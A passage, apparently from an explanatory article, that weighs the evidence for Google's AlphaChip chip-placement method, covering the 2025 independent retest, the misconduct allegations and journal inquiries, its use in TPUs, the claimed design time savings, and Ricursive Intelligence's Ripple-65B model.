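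More public tests would help compare AlphaChip with other methods. Markov reports that on the 17 circuits from 2004, AlphaChip's estimated wirelength was about 20% longer than other methods'. These circuits are so old that Cheng and colleagues dropped them from their retest. Goldie and colleagues point to a follow-up study that used public contest designs from 2015, but Markov replies that those designs have only a few macros. When the magazine Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results, it received none.

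### The 2025 retest

The latest and most thorough evidence is the retest that Cheng and colleagues published in a journal in late 2025. It covers three designs, Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group, each in 45, 12 and 7 nanometres. Experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego contributed the human layouts. The group used Cadence's software to take every layout through to finished wiring, whereas the Nature paper's measurements came from an earlier stage, when the wires were only roughly planned.

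They also strengthened annealing again. It now runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses nine times to replace all the layouts with copies of the eight best.

The table counts the cases in which each competitor beat AlphaChip fine-tuned from Google's checkpoint.

| Competitor | Shorter routed wires | Lower power | Better TNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| CMP | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
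| Annealing | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| RePlAce (2024 version) | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The results for the 7-nanometre process, the closest to Google's technology, show how large the differences are. TNS is given as the size of the timing violations, so lower is better.

| Method | Ariane: wires (m) | Ariane: TNS (ns) | BlackParrot: wires (m) | BlackParrot: TNS (ns) | MemPool Group: wires (m) | MemPool Group: TNS (ns) |
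|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 1.01 | 105 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 27.2 | 629 |
| Annealing | 0.89 | 141 | 7.27 | 425 | 26.9 | 941 |
| RePlAce | 0.92 | 124 | 6.72 | 590 | 26.2 | 820 |
| CMP | 0.84 | 146 | 6.10 | 240 | 23.3 | 225 |
| Human experts | 1.18 | 82 | 6.52 | 357 | 24.6 | 193 |

Human experts did better than AlphaChip on the six cases with the larger designs. In five of them, the human layouts were better on every final measurement, and in the sixth they were worse only on standard-cell area, by 0.05%. Across all nine cases, the human layouts had better timing, as measured by TNS, but a worse proxy cost, which is what AlphaChip optimises.

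CMP's wires were 9% to 34% shorter than AlphaChip's. They were the shortest of all in eight of the nine cases, and annealing's were 2% shorter in the other.

AlphaChip and annealing were more closely matched. Annealing had the lower proxy cost in six cases, while AlphaChip had the lower proxy cost in all three cases on MemPool Group, the design with the most macros. Cheng and colleagues say AlphaChip had the better TNS in six cases, but their table shows five.

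At least one of those five wins depends on an unlucky annealing run. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, AlphaChip's violations came to 105 ns and annealing's to 141 ns. Cheng and colleagues ran annealing ten times on this design, and the runs averaged 94 ns, with 141 the worst. Nine AlphaChip runs from scratch averaged 160 ns, with wires 12% longer than annealing's. Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the runs on the larger designs, so small differences there mean little.

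AlphaChip was still behind on an even larger design. Google has stressed that it uses AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros, so Cheng and colleagues tested the version of Ariane that has 532. The annealing layout had 12% less estimated wirelength than AlphaChip's, and the CMP layout had 22% less. The public file for this design lacks the data needed to measure timing and power.

The retest has other limits. Cheng and colleagues had no TPU blocks to test on, and Google's blocks affected the results only through the checkpoint. They used the old method for placing clusters, and left a trial with DREAMPlace out of the final paper on the reviewers' advice. Cadence makes both CMP and the software that measured the layouts. This could favour CMP, but it would not explain the results of annealing or the human experts.

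Google's results and the retest can both be correct, because they cover different designs. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble those it was trained on, or Google's engineers may tune it better. But on the designs that outsiders can check, AlphaChip does not match experts or the best commercial program, and has no clear advantage over annealing.

### Formal inquiries

Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher and co-author of *Stronger Baselines*, told the company that he suspected fraud in the AlphaChip research. Google fired him in 2022, and he sued under California's whistleblower laws, alleging fraud and scientific misconduct. According to Markov, the lawsuit also alleges that Google had obtained better results with commercial programs before it submitted the Nature paper, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the blind study. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct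 and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee admitted having no evidence for his suspicion. The court refused Google's request to dismiss the case, holding that he had plausibly alleged retaliation, but it did not decide whether his allegations of fraud were true.

In September 2023, Nature added a note saying it was investigating the paper's performance claims. That month Kahng retracted the approving commentary he had written for the same issue as the paper. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that he had also reviewed the paper. Goldie and colleagues quote a Nature editor as telling them in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors, with more detail on the method and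 a result for one more TPU block. This outcome supports the authors against the charge of misconduct, but it adds little evidence about how AlphaChip compares with other methods. By 2026 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which published Markov's article, had also attached an expression of concern to that article and announced an inquiry into its content and the transparency of its disclosures.

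## Use in Google's chips, design time saved, and the step to Ricursive

Google put AlphaChip's layouts into production within months of the 2020 preprint. Goldie and colleagues list the uses Google has made public, giving the tape-out date for the TPUs and the date designers adopted the layouts for Axion, Google's general-purpose data-centre processor. Tape-out is when a company sends a finished design to the factory. Google DeepMind charted the wirelength savings in its September 2024 announcement, which gave AlphaChip its name, and the technology news site The Decoder quotes two of the figures.

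| Chip | Date | AlphaChip layouts | Average wirelength compared with human layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% shorter |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | – |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% shorter |
| Axion | March 2024 | 7 | – |

Goldie and colleagues add that other Alphabet hardware also uses AlphaChip, but that they can't yet disclose it.

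Some later accounts credit AlphaChip with four generations of TPU, while the announcement lists three. The fourth is probably the generation in the Nature paper. Goldie and colleagues call v5e, v5p and Trillium "three additional generations", which implies an earlier one, and Cheng and colleagues link Google's 7-nanometre technology to TPU v4. The list gives no number of layouts for that chip. Trillium was the latest public TPU when both 2024 documents appeared, so some accounts may instead be counting a newer one.

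### What production use shows

Google runs its AI services on TPUs, so its designers had strong reasons to reject layouts that missed their targets. Over three TPU generations, the number of AlphaChip layouts they used rose from 10 to 25, and Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip's share of blocks rose too. This is good evidence that the layouts were usable and that the engineers had nothing clearly better for those blocks.

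It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip places blocks better than people do. Neither Google DeepMind nor Goldie and colleagues say how many blocks each TPU contains, or whether the average savings include blocks where the engineers kept their own layout. Leaving those blocks out could exaggerate AlphaChip's advantage. If AlphaChip and the engineers each produced 5% shorter wires than the other on half of the blocks, and the engineers always chose the better layout, the blocks with AlphaChip layouts would show a 5% saving even though neither was better overall.

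Wirelength is also part of the proxy cost that AlphaChip optimises. Google DeepMind says the layouts led to higher-performing chips, but its announcement includes no timing or power measurements for the production blocks. Google has changed the method since the 2021 Nature paper, so success in later TPUs does not directly test the published version. For example, the production workflow no longer uses an initial placement to balance the clusters.

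Markov suggested that Google deployed AlphaChip as "dogfooding", or using its own product for the sake of using it, and let inferior layouts into its chips to prop up a research paper. Goldie and colleagues call the idea absurd, arguing that the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and Google cares far more about its efficiency than about a paper. They also say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better than the experts'.

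This reply is a good argument against the idea that Google knowingly accepted bad layouts. It is less convincing against a milder bias, since a team choosing between two layouts of similar quality loses little by taking the one its colleagues made. The developers and users also partly overlapped, because members of Google's chip implementation team co-wrote the Nature paper. The story of the reluctant TPU team also comes from the developers.

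### Use outside Google

MediaTek, a large chip designer, is the only outside company that Google DeepMind names as a user. In September 2024 one of its senior vice presidents announced that the company had extended AlphaChip to speed up the development of its most advanced chips. Google DeepMind says this also improved power, performance and chip area, but gives no figures. MediaTek says it combined the technique with "the industry's best practices", so outsiders can't tell how much AlphaChip contributed.

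Researchers have also built on the method. Cheng and colleagues mention a group that combined Circuit Training with simulated annealing to handle layouts that aren't simple rectangles, and tested the combination on confidential designs. They also list about a dozen other reinforcement-learning methods for macro placement, but say these papers use only old contest circuits and don't report final measurements after routing.

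As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no journal or conference paper in which outsiders had successfully reproduced the Nature paper's claims. Before releasing the code, Google had a second internal team replicate the results and then rewrite the method. A simple programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, but the team was not independent of Google and could presumably use the TPU blocks, which outsiders can't. AlphaChip's influence on research is easy to document, but the public evidence that other companies have used it in their chips is mostly MediaTek's statement.

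### What the six hours include

In the Nature paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues contrast "under six hours" for AlphaChip with months of intense work by engineers. In the preprint, they had compared the same six hours with several weeks.

The six hours cover only the fine-tuning on one block, not the 48 hours of pre-training, which a company can spread over all the blocks it places afterwards. Pre-training adds 9.6 hours per block if spread over the Nature paper's five test blocks, and about two hours if spread over 25 blocks, the number AlphaChip placed in Trillium.

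The six-hour figure also excludes time spent running the place-and-route tool, while the human figure includes many rounds of feedback from it. At 72 hours per run, the upper figure in the Nature paper, ten rounds would take 30 days, not counting the time spent moving macros. At four hours per run, Groeneveld's lower estimate, they would take less than two days. So waiting for the tool may account for a large part of the weeks the experts took.

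AlphaChip's layouts have to go through the same software at least once, and one run raises the total from six hours to between 10 hours and just over three days. That is still far less than several weeks, provided the engineers can accept the layout without further rounds.

Other placement programs were already fast. The preprint gives run times of 3 to 6 hours for AlphaChip, 1 to 3.5 hours for RePlAce and 18 hours for annealing. AlphaChip and annealing had the same number of CPU-hours for simulation (one CPU-hour is one processor working for an hour), so the annealing figure depends partly on how Google divided the work among machines. Mirhoseini and colleagues acknowledge that RePlAce is faster, but they judged three of its five layouts unusable. A fast program saves engineers weeks of work only if they can use its layouts, so the time AlphaChip saves depends on the quality of its layouts,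 which is disputed.

### Running times in the 2025 retest

Cheng and colleagues measured how long each method took on their public designs. The table shows results for the 45-nanometre BlackParrot and the version of Ariane with 532 macros. They counted one graphics processor as ten CPUs when calculating CPU-hours.

| Method | BlackParrot: hours | BlackParrot: CPU-hours | Ariane with 532 macros: hours |
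|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 64.0 | 21,507 | 188.7 |
| Annealing | 11.2 | 896 | 10.0 |
| CMP | 0.33 | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| RePlAce | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.17 |

AlphaChip would run faster at Google than it did for Cheng and colleagues, who estimated from training speeds that their runs would take about 2.6 times as long as on the hardware Google suggests. They also deliberately trained for twice the recommended number of rounds.

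As a rough correction, dividing by 2.6 and then by 2 reduces AlphaChip's time to about 12 hours for BlackParrot and 36 hours for the large Ariane. The ordinary 45-nanometre Ariane, which took 36 hours in the retest, would need about 7 hours. Google's six hours therefore seem realistic for a block with 133 macros, but blocks with several hundred would take much longer on the same hardware.

Cheng and colleagues chose the number of annealing steps so that every run would finish within 12 hours on their slowest server. A run that took 11 hours on that server finished in about three on a newer processor.

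Even with half the training, AlphaChip would have used far more total computation than annealing, about 10,800 CPU-hours on BlackParrot, or 12 times as many. Six hours on Google's own setup in the Nature paper, with 16 graphics processors and 512 collecting processes, comes to roughly 4,000 CPU-hours by the same counting rule.

At Google Cloud's prices in March 2025, AlphaChip's setup cost $33.06 per hour and annealing's cost $3.21, so the run on the large Ariane would cost about $6,200 with AlphaChip and $32 with annealing. For the larger designs, Cheng and colleagues allowed up to two more full attempts when training did not converge, which can add to AlphaChip's cost. A company that spends years on a chip would pay $6,200 to save an engineer several weeks, but it has less reason to do so when the $32 run also produces shorter wires, as it did on this design.

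Human experts in the main comparison needed less than 12 hours for each design, which is the hardest figure to reconcile with Google's claim. On the larger designs, their layouts were also mostly better than AlphaChip's. The weeks or months that Google reports could still be accurate, because engineers on a production chip may have to revise a block many times as the logic changes and the timing targets tighten. But the comparison suggests that an expert can produce a competent layout within hours, and that much of the remaining time goes into revisions. To save that time, AlphaChip would have to reduce the number of revisions or make each one faster.

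### Weeks saved in a project of years

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in the preprint that chips take years to design. Placement is only one stage, and engineers also plan the architecture, design the logic, turn it into gates and verify that it works. In a two-year project, saving four weeks on placement would shorten the schedule by about 4%, and only if the other work was waiting for placement. Savings on separate blocks don't simply add up, because different engineers can lay out different blocks at the same time.

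Google DeepMind says AlphaChip has accelerated the TPU design cycle, but doesn't say by how much. The tape-out dates show no acceleration. TPU v5p taped out 13 months after v5e, and Trillium taped out 13 months after v5p, although AlphaChip placed more blocks each time. This is weak evidence against a speedup, because product plans also determine tape-out dates and the engineers may have used the time they saved to improve the chips.

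### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to apply AI to chip development more broadly. Their argument dates back to the preprint. Because a chip takes years to design, designers must guess what AI models will need two to five years later. If AI shortened the design cycle, chips could suit the models in use when they are released. These chips would speed up progress in AI, and the improved AI would design the next ones. The company calls this recursive self-improvement and predicts a "Cambrian explosion" of custom chips.

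AlphaChip supports part of this argument, since its use in TPUs shows that a learned method can handle one stage of design well enough for production. A large reduction in design time would require similar progress in the other stages, and manufacturing the chips and installing them in data centres would still take time. AlphaChip's developers also haven't shown that the TPUs it helped design made it any better at placement. Its published improvements come from practice on more blocks.

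Ricursive Intelligence released a language model, Ripple-65B Preview, in November 2026. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes it as a general-purpose variant of the proprietary model behind its chip-design platform. Ripple has 65 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and was trained on 12 trillion tokens (fragments of text). According to TrustList's *Ripple-65B Preview* (2026), the weights are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use and modify them.

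Ripple scored 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents complete coding and other computer tasks. Reflection Beam, an American open model more than seven times Ripple's size, scored 80.1%. The company compared Ripple only with American open models. It says Ripple cost $32 million in total to develop, which it estimates is a tenth of what Beam cost. That estimate is rough, because it appears to rest on Beam's two months of training and a press report that Beam's developer had committed to spending $150 million a month on computing.

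Ripple generates text and code, so it is very different from AlphaChip. Coding ability is plausibly useful in chip design, because engineers describe circuits in code and control their design software with scripts. But the founders' case rests on better chips and shorter design times, and Ripple's announcement reports no results on either. A layout of a public design such as Ariane, with final timing and power measurements, would be much more informative than a coding score.

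Ricursive Intelligence designed Ripple's architecture to train and run efficiently on existing Nvidia hardware. The founders' argument also requires a step that Ripple doesn't demonstrate, in which their AI designs a new chip that makes the next model better or cheaper to train.
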